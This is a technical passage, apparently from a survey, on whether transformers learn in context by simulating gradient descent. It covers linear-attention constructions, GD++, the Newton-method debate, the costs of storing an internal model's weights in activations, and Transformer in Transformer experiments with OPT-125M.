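The loss is not convex, so training could get stuck before reaching the best weights. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that, with unlimited training tasks and a suitable random initialisation, gradient flow converges to a global minimum. Gradient flow is an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

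They also found that training on short prompts permanently limits the layer's accuracy. The layer's excess error shrinks at least as fast as $1/M + 1/N^2$, where $M$ is the length of the test prompt and $N$ the length of the training prompts, so the second term remains however long the test prompt is. It remains because the reduced step size is stored in the parameters. With standard Gaussian inputs, 10 dimensions and 10 examples per training prompt, the layer multiplies its estimate by 10/21. Even with unlimited examples at test time, it would predict only 48% of the correct value.

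Proofs and inspection of the weights both support the claim that a single layer of linear attention learns to perform gradient descent. The proofs also make this less surprising, because they show that the architecture can't implement a better algorithm.

### Deeper networks and GD++

Networks with more layers no longer match plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a network that applies the same linear-attention layer twice, and it predicted better than two steps of gradient descent. Its internal model aligned well with gradient descent early in training, but the alignment later declined. A modified algorithm, which they named GD++, matched the trained network almost perfectly.

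GD++ changes the labels as before, but in every layer it also multiplies each input, including the test input, by a matrix:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^{\top})\,x_j$$

The columns of $X$ are the example inputs, and $\gamma$ is a single number learned in training. A single head can perform both operations because its values contain the input as well as the residual, and the output matrix subtracts the input part with weight $\gamma$.

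The badly scaled prompt from the previous section shows the benefit. Its inputs were $(1,0)$ and $(0,0.1)$, and each plain layer removed only 0.5% of the error in the second weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the inputs become $(0.1,0)$ and $(0,0.099)$, which are almost equally long. The next layer can then use a learning rate of 200, which would have made the original problem diverge at once. That step removes all the remaining error on the first example and 98% on the second.

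More generally, each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $XX^{\top}$ (the matrix's size along one of its principal directions) becomes $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. A well-chosen $\gamma$ shrinks the large eigenvalues and hardly changes the small ones. For prompts with 25 examples, the researchers found eigenvalues between 0.097 and 7.7, and training settled on $\gamma = 0.099$. By the formula, this $\gamma$ reduces the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest from about 80 to about 16.

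For the repeated layer, the averaging test worked again with GD++ in place of gradient descent. A network with five separate layers also behaved almost exactly like GD++, once the researchers had tuned ten parameters, a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for each layer. But averaging its weights with the hand-written ones raised the loss, so the evidence that this network implements GD++ comes only from its behaviour.

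Ahn and colleagues give some theoretical support by showing that an algorithm of this kind, combined with a preconditioner, corresponds to a critical point of the training loss, where the gradient is zero or becomes arbitrarily small. This is weaker than their single-layer theorem, because the loss can have several critical points and they don't prove that this one is the lowest. But in their experiments, three-layer networks trained on five-dimensional inputs of unequal variance converged to it, with a loss near zero. The step sizes also grew from layer to layer, which makes sense if the earlier layers have already evened out the inputs.

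Von Oswald and colleagues also tested the nonlinear construction of Proposition 2 on sine waves with random amplitudes and phases. They trained one transformer without constraints and another with its attention weights fixed to implement a gradient step, so that only the feed-forward features were trained. The two transformers produced very similar curves, both before and after using the 10 examples in the prompt.

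Restoring the standard components made the match with gradient descent worse. One softmax head could not reproduce a gradient step, but two came much closer, and their unwanted entries nearly cancelled, as the derivation in the previous section predicts. Layer normalisation lowered accuracy and alignment.

When inputs and labels came as separate tokens, a two-layer network matched only one gradient step and took about ten times as long to train. Its loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Just before the drop, the first layer's output at each position had come to depend strongly on the next token. This is consistent with Proposition 3, in which the first layer copies labels next to their inputs and the second learns from the resulting pairs. The researchers could train this network only with softmax in the first layer, so softmax seems to help with the copying even though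 it hinders the gradient step.

### Least squares, ridge regression and depth

Akyürek and colleagues studied complete transformers, with softmax, feed-forward layers and layer normalisation. After a search over sizes, they chose 16 layers, a hidden size of 512 and four heads. They trained on prompts with 40 examples, mostly in eight dimensions, and compared the network with textbook methods. In eight dimensions, prompts with fewer than eight examples best distinguish the methods, because many weight vectors then fit the data perfectly and different methods produce different ones.

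Ordinary least squares, which picks the smallest weight vector that fits the examples, was clearly the closest match to the network. The squared difference between their predictions stayed below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. Nearest-neighbour averaging, one gradient step on all the examples, and one pass of gradient descent through them in order were all worse matches.

This result rules out a single step of gradient descent, but not many steps. Every gradient of the regression loss is a linear combination of the example inputs, so gradient descent that starts from zero stays within the directions those inputs span. If it runs long enough, it reaches the same smallest weight vector as least squares.

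When the researchers added noise to the labels, ridge regression became the best match for the network. The best-fitting penalty was always the one that minimises expected error, which is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true weights. A short prompt doesn't reveal that ratio, so the network must have learned it from its training data.

The algorithm that best matched a network also depended on the network's depth. One gradient step matched one-layer networks best, though poorly. Ridge regression was the best match for networks with two to four layers, and least squares for those with eight or more. Akyürek and colleagues describe these as phases in which the network changes its algorithm. But a single algorithm that runs for longer in deeper networks would look much the same, since stopping gradient descent early also keeps the weights small. For example, given the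 prompt "1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 →", ridge regression with a penalty of 5 gives a weight of $15/(5+5) = 1.5$, the same weight as after the first gradient step in the opening section.

Akyürek and colleagues used probes, small networks trained to predict a chosen quantity from the transformer's activations. In a four-dimensional problem, the probes could recover the sum of the $y_i x_i$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weight vector from around layer 12. Gradient descent and the direct formula for least squares both need the sum before they can produce the weights, so this order fits both methods and can't distinguish between them. The probes needed a hidden layer to work well, so the transformer stores these quantities in some nonlinear form, unlike any of the hand-written constructions.

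### The case for a second-order method

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues later argued in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* that transformers have a strong bias towards learning gradient-based routines. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) disagreed. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, they argued that trained transformers resemble the iterative Newton method, a second-order method that uses both the slope and the curvature of the loss. Gradient descent is a first-order method, which uses only the slope.

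This method approximates the inverse that least squares needs. Let $S = \sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}$. Starting from a rough guess $M_0$ for the inverse of $S$, it repeats

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k$$

and uses $M_k \sum_i y_i x_i$ as its weights. It never divides, so a network that can multiply and subtract matrices can run it.

In the toy prompt, $S = 1^2 + 2^2 = 5$ and the sum of $y_i x_i$ is 15. Starting from $M_0 = 0.1$ gives a weight of 1.5, the same as the first gradient step with the learning rate of 0.2 used earlier. The predictions for the query 4, whose correct answer is 12, then develop like this:

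| Update | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton | Gradient steps needed to match Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 11.25 | 4 |
| 4 | 11.25 | 11.95 | 8 |
| 5 | 11.63 | 12.00 | 16 |

Each gradient step multiplies the remaining error by a constant, here one half, while each Newton update squares the fraction of the error that remains. From this starting point, Newton's method produces some of the same predictions as gradient descent but skips most of them, because each update doubles the equivalent number of gradient steps.

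The gap widens on badly scaled data. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $S$. To reduce the error to $\epsilon$, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to $\kappa \log(1/\epsilon)$, while the Newton method needs about $\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon)$.

Gradient descent and Newton's method reach the same solution, so Fu and colleagues compared their progress toward it. They trained the GPT-2 architecture from the first experiments on linear regression, then fitted a separate output layer to the activations at each depth to get the network's best prediction so far. Between layers 3 and 8, the error fell at an accelerating rate, as it does under Newton's method. Each middle layer improved the prediction by roughly as much as three Newton updates. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the transformer grew exponentially with depth,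 and some single layers matched hundreds of steps. Badly scaled inputs hardly slowed the transformer.

Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer can perform one Newton update per layer, plus a fixed number of extra layers. The trained network progresses three times as fast, so it can't be using that construction. They show that it progresses faster than plain gradient descent can, but how it does so remains an open question.

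GD++ is a candidate. It transforms the inputs in every layer, which turns $S$ into $(I-\gamma S)\,S\,(I-\gamma S)$. The result contains the third power of $S$, the next layer produces the ninth, and so on. Plain gradient descent raises the highest power by only one per step, while the Newton method roughly doubles it. GD++ can therefore keep pace with a second-order method, even though it looks like gradient descent with a small correction. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) later found a variant of gradient descent that imitates the iterative Newton method, and they count this in favour of their own view. The remaining disagreement is largely about names, since both camps accept that deep networks correct for curvature and so do more in each layer than a plain gradient step.

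### Inputs unlike the training data

Unlike least squares, the network in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* loses accuracy when the inputs are rescaled. With 40 examples, tripling all the inputs raised its error from 0.0006 to 0.58, and dividing them by three raised it to 0.30. When the inputs varied far more in some directions than in others, the network did about as well as least squares for the first 10 examples, but then its error stopped falling.

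These failures are evidence against the idea that the network literally computes least squares. They are equally strong evidence against the Newton method as Fu and colleagues define it, because that version sets its starting guess from the prompt and so adapts to the scale of the inputs. The failures are easier to reconcile with gradient descent. Tripling the inputs multiplies the curvature by nine, which makes a fixed learning rate overshoot, and dividing the inputs by three slows learning ninefold.

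When the researchers tripled the true weights and left the inputs unchanged, the network's error rose to 0.0278, about 46 times its original value. Least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent from zero, GD++ and the Newton method are all linear in the labels, so tripling the labels triples their predictions and their mistakes, and their squared error can rise at most ninefold. The network must therefore differ from all of them outside the range it trained on.

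The transformer did more than interpolate between familiar points. In one test, all the example inputs had the same pattern of positive and negative coordinates, while the query usually had a different one. The error after 40 examples was still only 0.004, much lower than it would have been for a method that relied on finding similar examples.

Zhang and colleagues can say exactly which changes break a single layer of linear attention. It tolerates noisy labels, unfamiliar weight vectors and, with long prompts, queries from a new distribution. It does not tolerate examples with a new covariance. If training inputs had covariance $\Lambda$ and test inputs have $\Lambda'$, then with long prompts its prediction is approximately

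$$\hat{y} \approx x^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda' w$$

and tripling all the inputs makes it nine times too large. Training on many different covariances doesn't solve the problem, because the layer has only one fixed matrix with which to correct them all. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, larger transformers with nonlinear components coped better, especially after training on varied covariances. This suggests that they compute at least part of the correction from the prompt.

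### When different algorithms give the same answers

When a prompt has too few examples to determine the weights, some regression methods give different answers, but least squares, the Newton method and a long run of gradient descent starting from zero still give the same one.

The training objective also makes it hard to infer a network's mechanism from its predictions. A network trained to minimise squared error on random regression tasks should approach the best possible predictor whatever its mechanism, and when the tasks' weights and noise are Gaussian, that predictor is ridge regression. Akyürek and colleagues therefore use comparisons of predictions as evidence of what the network computes, and use probes to study how it does so.

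How strong a claim "implements gradient descent" makes therefore depends on the architecture. For one layer of linear attention, it can be taken literally, because the trained matrices are those of a gradient step. For a stack of such layers, it means that one of a family of algorithms reproduces what the network does when its learning rates and $\gamma$ are fitted to the network. For a standard transformer, it usually means only that the predictions improve with depth as an iterative method's predictions improve over its steps.

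To support a stronger claim about a standard transformer, researchers would have to identify the quantities each layer passes on and show that later layers use them. Probes can find a weight vector in the activations even if the network never uses it. Researchers could test whether it does by altering the vector during the forward pass. If the network uses the vector as the weights of an internal model, the prediction for every query should change by the amount the altered weights imply.

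## The cost of storing an internal model in activations

Von Oswald and colleagues' single attention head needs little memory because it corrects the labels instead of storing the internal model's weights. This method no longer works when the internal model has a hidden layer.

If the internal model for the earlier prompt "1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 →" has one hidden unit, $\hat{y} = w_2\max(0, w_1x)$, and both weights start at 1, it predicts 1 and 2 for the examples, and the gradient is −5 for each weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, both weights become 1.5 and the predictions become 2.25 and 4.5. Recording this step by lowering the labels to 1.75 and 3.5 and leaving the weights at 1 would give the correct residuals, 0.75 and 1.5, but the wrong gradient for the next step. The gradient for $w_2$ also depends on the hidden unit's output, which the step changed from $x$ to $1.5x$. Its true value is −2.81,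 but the shifted labels give −1.88. The gradient for $w_1$ depends on $w_2$, which also changed, so it is off by the same amount.

So the simulator has to store either the weights themselves or enough about past updates to reconstruct their effect. A later section covers designs that store only the change in the weights. Since updated weights have to be activations, they can go either inside every token's vector or in extra positions that hold nothing else.

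### Weights inside every token

Akyürek and colleagues put the weights inside the tokens. They treat each token's vector as a workspace divided into slots, and build learning algorithms out of four operations:

- **Move** copies a slot of one token into a slot of a later token.
- **Multiply** reads two slots of a token as matrices and writes their product into a third.
- **Divide** divides the contents of a slot by the absolute value of a single entry.
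- **Affine** multiplies two slots by fixed matrices and adds the results, plus a constant.

They prove that one transformer layer can perform any of these. Attention does the moving, with positional encodings that make a head attend to exactly one earlier token. The feed-forward part does most of the arithmetic, which is awkward because it applies a nonlinear function, here the GeLU (a smooth relative of $\max(0,x)$). For large inputs the GeLU is almost exactly linear, so a layer that only needs to add can put in a large constant beforehand and take it out afterwards. Near zero the GeLU is curved, and the curvature gives multiplication:

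$$xy \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\big[\mathrm{GeLU}(x+y) - \mathrm{GeLU}(x) - \mathrm{GeLU}(y)\big]$$

For 0.1 and 0.2, this gives 0.0195, while the true product is 0.02. If the layer first divides both numbers by 10 and then multiplies the result by 100, the error falls from 2.6% to about 0.03%.

A transformer can perform division using layer normalisation, which divides a vector by its standard deviation. If a very large multiple of some number $c$ dominates the vector, the standard deviation is proportional to $|c|$, so normalising divides everything else in the vector by $|c|$.

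The first theorem says that a transformer can take a gradient step on one example of a linear regression problem with a constant number of layers and a hidden size of $O(d)$, meaning proportional to the number of input dimensions. Here is the chain of operations for the prompt "1 → 3, 2 →", with a starting weight of 1 and the update $w' = w - 0.5\,(wx_1 - y_1)\,x_1$:

| Operation | What it writes | Value |
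|---|---|---|
| Move | $x_1$, next to its label | 1 |
| Affine | $wx_1$ | 1 |
| Affine | $wx_1 - y_1$ | −2 |
| Multiply | $(wx_1 - y_1)\,x_1$ | −2 |
| Affine | $w$ | 1 |
| Affine | $w'$ | 2 |
| Move | $w'$, next to the query $x_2$ | 2 |
| Multiply | $w'x_2$, the prediction | 4 |

The proof has one more operation, for the penalty in ridge regression. Another gradient step can then read the new weight from the token's vector and repeat the procedure with the next example. Since each step uses one example, a pass through $n$ examples needs a number of layers proportional to $n$. Ding and colleagues counted eight layers per step, so 40 examples would take 320 layers.

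The second theorem concerns ridge regression. A transformer can build up the inverse it requires, that of $\lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}$, with the Sherman–Morrison formula from 1950, which updates a known inverse when one example arrives:

$$(A + xx^{\top})^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}x\,x^{\top}A^{-1}}{1 + x^{\top}A^{-1}x}$$

The only division is by a single number. In the toy prompt with a penalty of 5, the inverse starts at 1/5. The example with input 1 changes it to 1/6, and the example with input 2 changes it to 1/10. Multiplying 1/10 by 15, the sum of the $y_ix_i$, gives the ridge weight of 1.5 found earlier.

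One such update again takes a constant number of layers, but $A^{-1}$ has $d^2$ entries and every token's vector must have room for them, so the hidden size is $O(d^2)$. The slots in the published chain add up to $3d^2 + 5d + 3$ entries, or 235 when $d = 8$ and 851 when $d = 16$, not counting any scratch space for the multiplications.

Quadratic growth in the hidden size makes it impractical to store a neural network this way. One 768-by-768 weight matrix would take up about 590,000 entries in every token's activations. The simulator's own weight matrices would need about that many rows and columns, so each would have roughly 350 billion parameters, twice as many as all of GPT-3.

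### The price of one dot product

A more efficient design keeps the internal weights in memory and copies one row at a time into the token that needs it. Panigrahi and colleagues calculated what this requires for the smallest useful operation, the dot product of a weight row $w$ and an activation vector $x$, each with 768 entries.

Together, $w$ and $x$ fill 1,536 entries of the token. A feed-forward module that uses the GeLU method to multiply them needs at least 4.7 million parameters, the size of two square matrices of width 1,536 ($2 \times 1536^2$). Fetching $w$ from memory takes an attention module with another 1.7 million parameters, about the size of three 768-by-768 matrices for queries, keys and values. The reported total is 6.4 million parameters for a calculation with 768 multiplications.

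Nearly all of the feed-forward parameters would be zero. The GeLU method uses two or three hidden units for each multiplication, and each unit takes one or two numbers as input, so only about 5,000 entries in the two matrices are nonzero. But a standard transformer stores its matrices in full, so the zeros still count toward its size.

A 768-by-768 matrix needs 768 of these dot products. If each has its own parameters, the matrix requires 4.9 billion parameters. A 125-million-parameter model with 12 layers has the equivalent of 144 such matrices, so simulating one forward run requires about 700 billion parameters. Backpropagation and the second forward run would raise the total well above a trillion, in line with Panigrahi and colleagues' estimate of trillions.

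### Weights in positions of their own

Attention already computes dot products between queries and keys. If the weight row $w$ has its own position and serves as a key, and $x$ supplies the query, then the attention score is $w \cdot x$. This requires no copying beforehand and no feed-forward computation. Panigrahi and colleagues estimate that the same dot product takes 1.7 million parameters.

That is only about a quarter of the earlier price, but the saving on a whole matrix is much larger, because one head scores $x$ against every position at once. Put row $w_i$ of the matrix $W$ at position $i$, together with a marker $e_i$ that has a single 1 in slot $i$ and serves as the value. Linear attention then outputs

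$$\sum_i (w_i \cdot x)\,e_i = Wx$$

so one module with a few million parameters applies all 590,000 weights, where the previous design needed billions. Every text token can use the same module at the same time.

The idea of attending to stored weights comes from *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023), which describes a transformer designed to run any program. Its input sequence has three parts: a memory that holds data, including the internal model's weights; commands that make up the program; and a scratchpad for calculations. Each command has the form "apply function $f$ to the contents of addresses $a$ and $b$, store the result at $c$, and jump to line $p$ if a certain number is zero or less".

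An address is a position number written in binary, with −1 in place of 0. With eight positions, the addresses are vectors such as $(1,-1,1)$. The dot product of an address with itself is 3, and with any other address it is at most 1, so if the scores are multiplied by a large factor, the softmax puts nearly all its weight on the matching position. In the construction, the scratchpad also matches its own pointer, so attention returns the average of the old contents and the new. The feed-forward part then removes the old contents.

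To make matrix multiplication work despite the softmax, Giannou and colleagues add an extra entry with a very high score, which absorbs almost all of the attention weight. The small weights left for the other entries are then nearly linear in their scores.

With these parts, a 13-layer transformer with one attention head can train a network with one hidden layer by stochastic gradient descent, updating the weights after each example. The backpropagation program has 35 lines. Because each $d \times d$ matrix is spread over $d$ positions, the transformer's hidden size grows in proportion to $d$, plus the logarithm of the number of examples for the addresses. Storing a matrix inside every token made the hidden size grow with $d^2$.

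The design uses more positions instead. Storing all 144 matrices of the 125-million-parameter model this way at once would fill about 110,000 positions of width 768, while GPT-3 reads at most 2,048 tokens. Transformer in Transformer adopts the idea but gives each of its layers only the weights it needs.

### Layers for each gradient step

Besides storage, every stage of the calculation uses up layers. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a construction that needs far fewer layers per step than that of Akyürek and colleagues. For a linear model and any smooth convex loss, including that of logistic regression, it uses $L + 1$ layers to approximate $L$ gradient steps on all the examples.

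Their construction also extends the one-layer gradient step beyond squared error. Suppose that every token holds a copy of the current weights $w$. When it attends to example $i$, a head can compute a score of the form $a\,(w \cdot x_i) + b\,y_i + c$, because $w$ is in the query and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are in the key. Bai and colleagues replace the softmax with $\max(0, \cdot)$, so each head outputs a ramp, and a weighted sum of ramps can approximate the slope of the loss at that example. For squared error, two heads are exact:

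$$w \cdot x_i - y_i = \max(0,\, w \cdot x_i - y_i) - \max(0,\, y_i - w \cdot x_i)$$

Approximating a logistic loss more closely requires more attention heads. The values supply $x_i$, and the layer adds the resulting gradient step to $w$. Because the loss is convex, the approximation errors of successive steps add up rather than multiply.

For an internal network with one hidden layer, Bai and colleagues' construction needs $2L$ transformer layers to take $L$ approximate gradient descent steps. The loss is no longer convex, so the earlier guarantee about errors doesn't apply.

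For deeper internal networks, *In-Context Deep Learning via Transformer Models* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction that uses $(2N+4)L$ transformer layers to run $L$ steps of gradient descent on an $N$-layer ReLU network. The $2N$ is roughly what one would expect, since each step must go forwards through the $N$ layers and then back. The construction is general, and it does not use the fewest layers possible for small networks. With $N = 2$ it uses eight layers per step, four times as many as the construction by Bai and colleagues.

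The last column of this table shows how far each construction would get in 96 layers, the depth of the largest GPT-3 model:

| Construction | Internal model | Layers for $L$ steps | Steps in 96 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Oswald and colleagues | Linear, squared error | $L$ | 96 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Linear, squared error, one example per step | about $8L$ | 12 |
| Bai and colleagues | Linear, convex loss | $L+1$ | 95 |
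| Bai and colleagues | One hidden layer | $2L$ | 48 |
| Wu and colleagues | 6-layer ReLU network | $16L$ | 6 |
| Wu and colleagues | 12-layer ReLU network | $28L$ | 3 |

Three steps is very few for training a network from scratch, though it might be enough to adjust one that already works. A ReLU network is simpler to train than a transformer, which also requires backpropagating through attention and layer normalisation.

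Wu and colleagues also experimented on synthetic data with networks of three, four and six layers, and report that in-context learning performed as well as training those networks directly. As before, equal performance is weak evidence about which method the transformer uses.

### Running the same layers again

Many of these constructions use an identical block of layers for each gradient step. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that a single block can then be reused for every step, which gives a looped transformer. The number of parameters no longer depends on the number of steps.

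Giannou and colleagues' machine takes this furthest. Its 13 layers execute one command, then take their output sequence as input and execute the next. A longer program or a deeper internal network requires more passes through them but no additional layers.

Running time grows with the number of hidden units, because nine of the 35 lines in the backpropagation program repeat for each one. For the toy network with one hidden unit, a training step on one example takes 35 rounds of 13 layers each, or 455 layers of computation. With 100 hidden units, it takes about 926 rounds, or 12,000 layers. Doing this in a single forward pass would require an absurdly deep transformer, with about 12,000 layers that repeat. A 13-layer transformer would need hundreds of passes, but the hypothesis about in-context learning concerns a single pass.

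A language model runs once for each token it generates. In *Chain-of-Thought Gradient Descent*, Chen, Ganti and colleagues use this repetition to get around the limits of a single pass. Their construction uses the generated tokens as a growing workspace, so a transformer of constant depth can simulate any number of gradient steps on an internal network of any size.

The looped transformer returns all of its activations to its first layer, whereas a language model responding to an ordinary prompt returns only the token it chose, typically one of tens of thousands. To carry an internal model's updated weights from one step to the next, the language model would have to encode them in tokens, which hold very little information, or reconstruct them from earlier positions each time. This kind of loop also doesn't help explain how GPT-3 answers "12" to the toy prompt, because GPT-3 produces that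 answer without generating any intermediate text.

Giannou and colleagues caution that their design has nothing in common with how real language models are trained. The input to their design is a program with addresses and reserved memory, rather than text like a user's prompt.

### Upper bounds and lower bounds

All the sizes given so far are upper bounds on the size needed. A construction with 6.4 million parameters proves that 6.4 million are enough, but a thousand might also be enough. Showing that a transformer of some size can't train a given internal model would require proving that every possible setting of its parameters fails, which these constructions don't do.

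Von Oswald and colleagues' single head and Transformer in Transformer have already brought these bounds down a long way.

Trained networks give another reason to doubt that the constructions are efficient. Akyürek and colleagues found that a trained transformer could come close to ridge regression with a hidden size of 16 in eight dimensions and 32 in sixteen dimensions. Their Sherman–Morrison construction needs at least 235 and 851, respectively. They conclude that training finds more efficient ways to use the space, but the trained network may instead use a different algorithm, such as repeated gradient steps, which needs only $O(d)$ space. They also tested how the required size grows across seven input dimensions from 1 to 20. A single head was always enough, but the required depth and hidden size rose in jumps, so the data don't give a clean scaling law.

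The contrast is greater for nonlinear tasks. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, a 12-layer transformer learned random two-layer networks from 100 examples each. Giannou and colleagues' program would need over a million layers' worth of computation to go through 100 examples once, so the trained transformer isn't following that program.

A transformer may also be able to make good predictions without training a deep internal model. The construction in *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (2025) first computes a set of features, then fits a model to them with gradient-type steps, using two layers per step. As in von Oswald and colleagues' Proposition 2, only the final fit depends on the prompt, so no hidden-layer weights have to be stored or changed.

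True lower bounds are scarce. Giannou and colleagues state in passing that to run iterative programs such as stochastic gradient descent, a transformer must either loop or grow with the length of the program, unless some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are false. Roughly, the conjectures are that some step-by-step computations can't be done in a fixed number of parallel stages. A transformer's layers are such stages. Chen and colleagues similarly claim that simulating more steps or a larger internal model in one pass takes a deeper or wider transformer.

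Neither claim rules out much in practice, because both concern growth without limit. They don't determine whether 96 layers are too few for three gradient steps on a particular network. Some long computations also have shortcuts. Giannou and colleagues mention work in which shallow transformers reproduce the result of a finite automaton (a simple machine that reads a sequence one symbol at a time) with fewer layers than the automaton takes steps. Newton's method is a similar shortcut for least squares.

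A lower bound on storage would be even harder to get, because a simulator may not need 125 million activations to represent a fine-tuned model with 125 million weights. The starting weights are fixed and can stay in the parameters, so the fine-tuned weights depend only on the prompt, which is already in the activations. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains at most about 2 kilobytes of information, whereas the weights take up 250 megabytes at 16 bits each. A simulator could in principle compute each weight when it needs it and never store them all, though it is unknown how many layers this would take.

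## How well Transformer in Transformer works, and what that shows

Transformer in Transformer uses approximations to keep the simulator small. For example, its backward pass ignores the part of the gradient that flows through the internal model's attention scores. To check that the internal model still learns despite these approximations, Panigrahi and colleagues tested the construction with two small pretrained language models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, as internal models. They compared the results with those of the same models left unchanged and after ordinary fine-tuning by an outside program.

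### Predicting the rest of a passage

The first test used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The internal model trained on the first 30 to 90% of a sequence and then predicted the rest. The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

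| Share used for training | GPT-2, unchanged | GPT-2, fine-tuned | GPT-2 in the construction | OPT-125M, unchanged | OPT-125M, fine-tuned | OPT-125M in the construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25.6 | 24.9 | 25.1 | 29.6 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| 50% | 24.9 | 24.0 | 24.3 | 28.8 | 28.2 | 28.4 |
| 70% | 24.5 | 23.5 | 23.8 | 28.0 | 27.4 | 27.5 |
| 90% | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.6 | 28.0 | 27.4 | 27.4 |

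Transformer in Transformer outperformed the unchanged model every time. It achieved about two thirds of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning with GPT-2, and between half and all of it with OPT-125M, so its approximations reduce performance only to a limited extent.

The improvement is small, though. At 90%, the construction lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 3%, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by only 5%. Only the differences within a row are evidence of internal training. The numbers fall down each column even for the unchanged model, presumably because later tokens have more text before them.

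Panigrahi and colleagues also tried two losses that need less computation because the simulator doesn't have to compute a softmax over the internal model's whole vocabulary. One was the squared distance between the internal model's output vector and the next token's embedding. Both losses barely improved perplexity, so the researchers kept the standard one.

### Classifying short texts

The second test used seven classification tasks. In five of them (SST-2, MR, CR, MPQA and Amazon Polarity), the model classifies a review or phrase as positive or negative. In Subj it decides whether a sentence is subjective, and in AGNews it identifies the topic of a news item. The model reads the text followed by a short prompt such as "Sentiment:", and its answer is the label word it gives the highest probability. Random guessing would average about 46% accuracy, since AGNews has four labels and the others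 have two.

The internal model trained on 32 labelled examples or, when given none, on the unlabelled text of the test input. Panigrahi and colleagues report most results both with and without calibration, which corrects for a model's general preference for certain label words by dividing each word's probability by its probability after the prompt alone. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.6 and "negative" 0.2 after a bare "Sentiment:", but 0.5 and 0.3 after a particular review. The answer is "positive" without calibration but "negative" with it, because 0.3/0.2 is greater than 0.5/0.6.

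Average accuracy over the seven tasks, in percent, was:

| Model | No examples | 32 examples | No examples, calibrated | 32 examples, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, unchanged | 68.6 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 62.2 |
| OPT-125M, fine-tuned | 73.2 | 74.6 | 61.1 | 74.1 |
| OPT-125M in the construction | 72.0 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 74.3 |
| OPT-1.3B, unchanged | 57.5 | 75.3 | 62.9 | 80.2 |

The table includes OPT-1.3B because it has roughly as many parameters as the simulator. The construction scores close to ordinary fine-tuning in all four columns, which supports the conclusion from the perplexity test. With 32 examples and no calibration it scores 1.8 points higher, but there is no reason to think that approximate gradients are better than exact ones. The scores without examples are all multiples of 0.5, which would fit test sets of 200 inputs per task. If the test sets are that size, the standard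 error of each seven-task average is about 1.2 points, so gaps of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

### A weak baseline

The other comparisons in the table are harder to interpret because the unchanged models behave oddly. Adding 32 examples lowers OPT-125M's score from 68.6% to 50.5%. On MR, it scores exactly 50.0% with each of three random selections of examples, as a model would if it gave the same label to every input in a balanced test set. Calibration raises its accuracy from 58.7% to 83.5% on Subj and from 54.3% to 79.2% on MPQA, so on those tasks the model had picked up something useful that a preference for one label hid. On SST-2, calibration leaves the score at 50.8%.

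Length may also contribute. OPT-125M accepts at most 2,048 tokens, which leaves about 64 for each of 32 examples. Panigrahi and colleagues note that putting many examples in one input works badly for tasks with long texts, such as Amazon Polarity.

With no examples and no calibration, OPT-1.3B scores 11 points lower than OPT-125M, a model a tenth of its size. Calibration reverses the order, and 32 examples bring OPT-1.3B to 75.3%, so its low score probably comes from the choice of prompt and label words. Beating OPT-1.3B without examples therefore doesn't show that the construction helps, since the unchanged OPT-125M also beats it.

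These baselines also make it hard to tell how large the reported gains are. Panigrahi and colleagues describe the improvement over OPT-125M as 12 to 16 points with 32 examples. The averages in their tables give 25.9 points without calibration and 12.1 with it, and neither matches the 16. Most of the 25.9-point gain arises because OPT-125M scores much worse with the examples in its prompt. Removing them would recover 18.1 points, leaving a gain of 7.8 over OPT-125M's best unaided score.

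### How the settings affect the result

Even 7.8 points is generous, because the researchers could choose among many settings. In Single mode, each example is a separate input and the internal model trains on a batch of them. In Multi mode, all the examples form one long input, as in ordinary in-context learning. The loss can cover only the label words or every token. The researchers also split a fixed amount of computation in three ways, updating all 12 layers once, the top six layers twice or the top three layers four times. (They list three steps for six layers in their text and two in their tables, but only two fits a budget of 12 layer updates.) The longest internal training they ran was therefore four steps, on three layers.

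The next table gives the uncalibrated averages for each setting with 32 examples. The natural baseline for Single mode is the unchanged model with no examples, since the test input doesn't share a prompt with the examples. For Multi mode, the baseline is the unchanged model with all 32 examples.

| Format and loss | Unchanged OPT-125M | 12 layers, 1 step | 6 layers, 2 steps | 3 layers, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
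| Single, label words | 68.6 | 68.2 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Single, all tokens | 68.6 | 69.0 | 68.9 | 68.7 |
| Multi, label words | 50.5 | 59.4 | 56.7 | 59.6 |
| Multi, all tokens | 50.5 | 51.9 | 50.9 | 50.6 |

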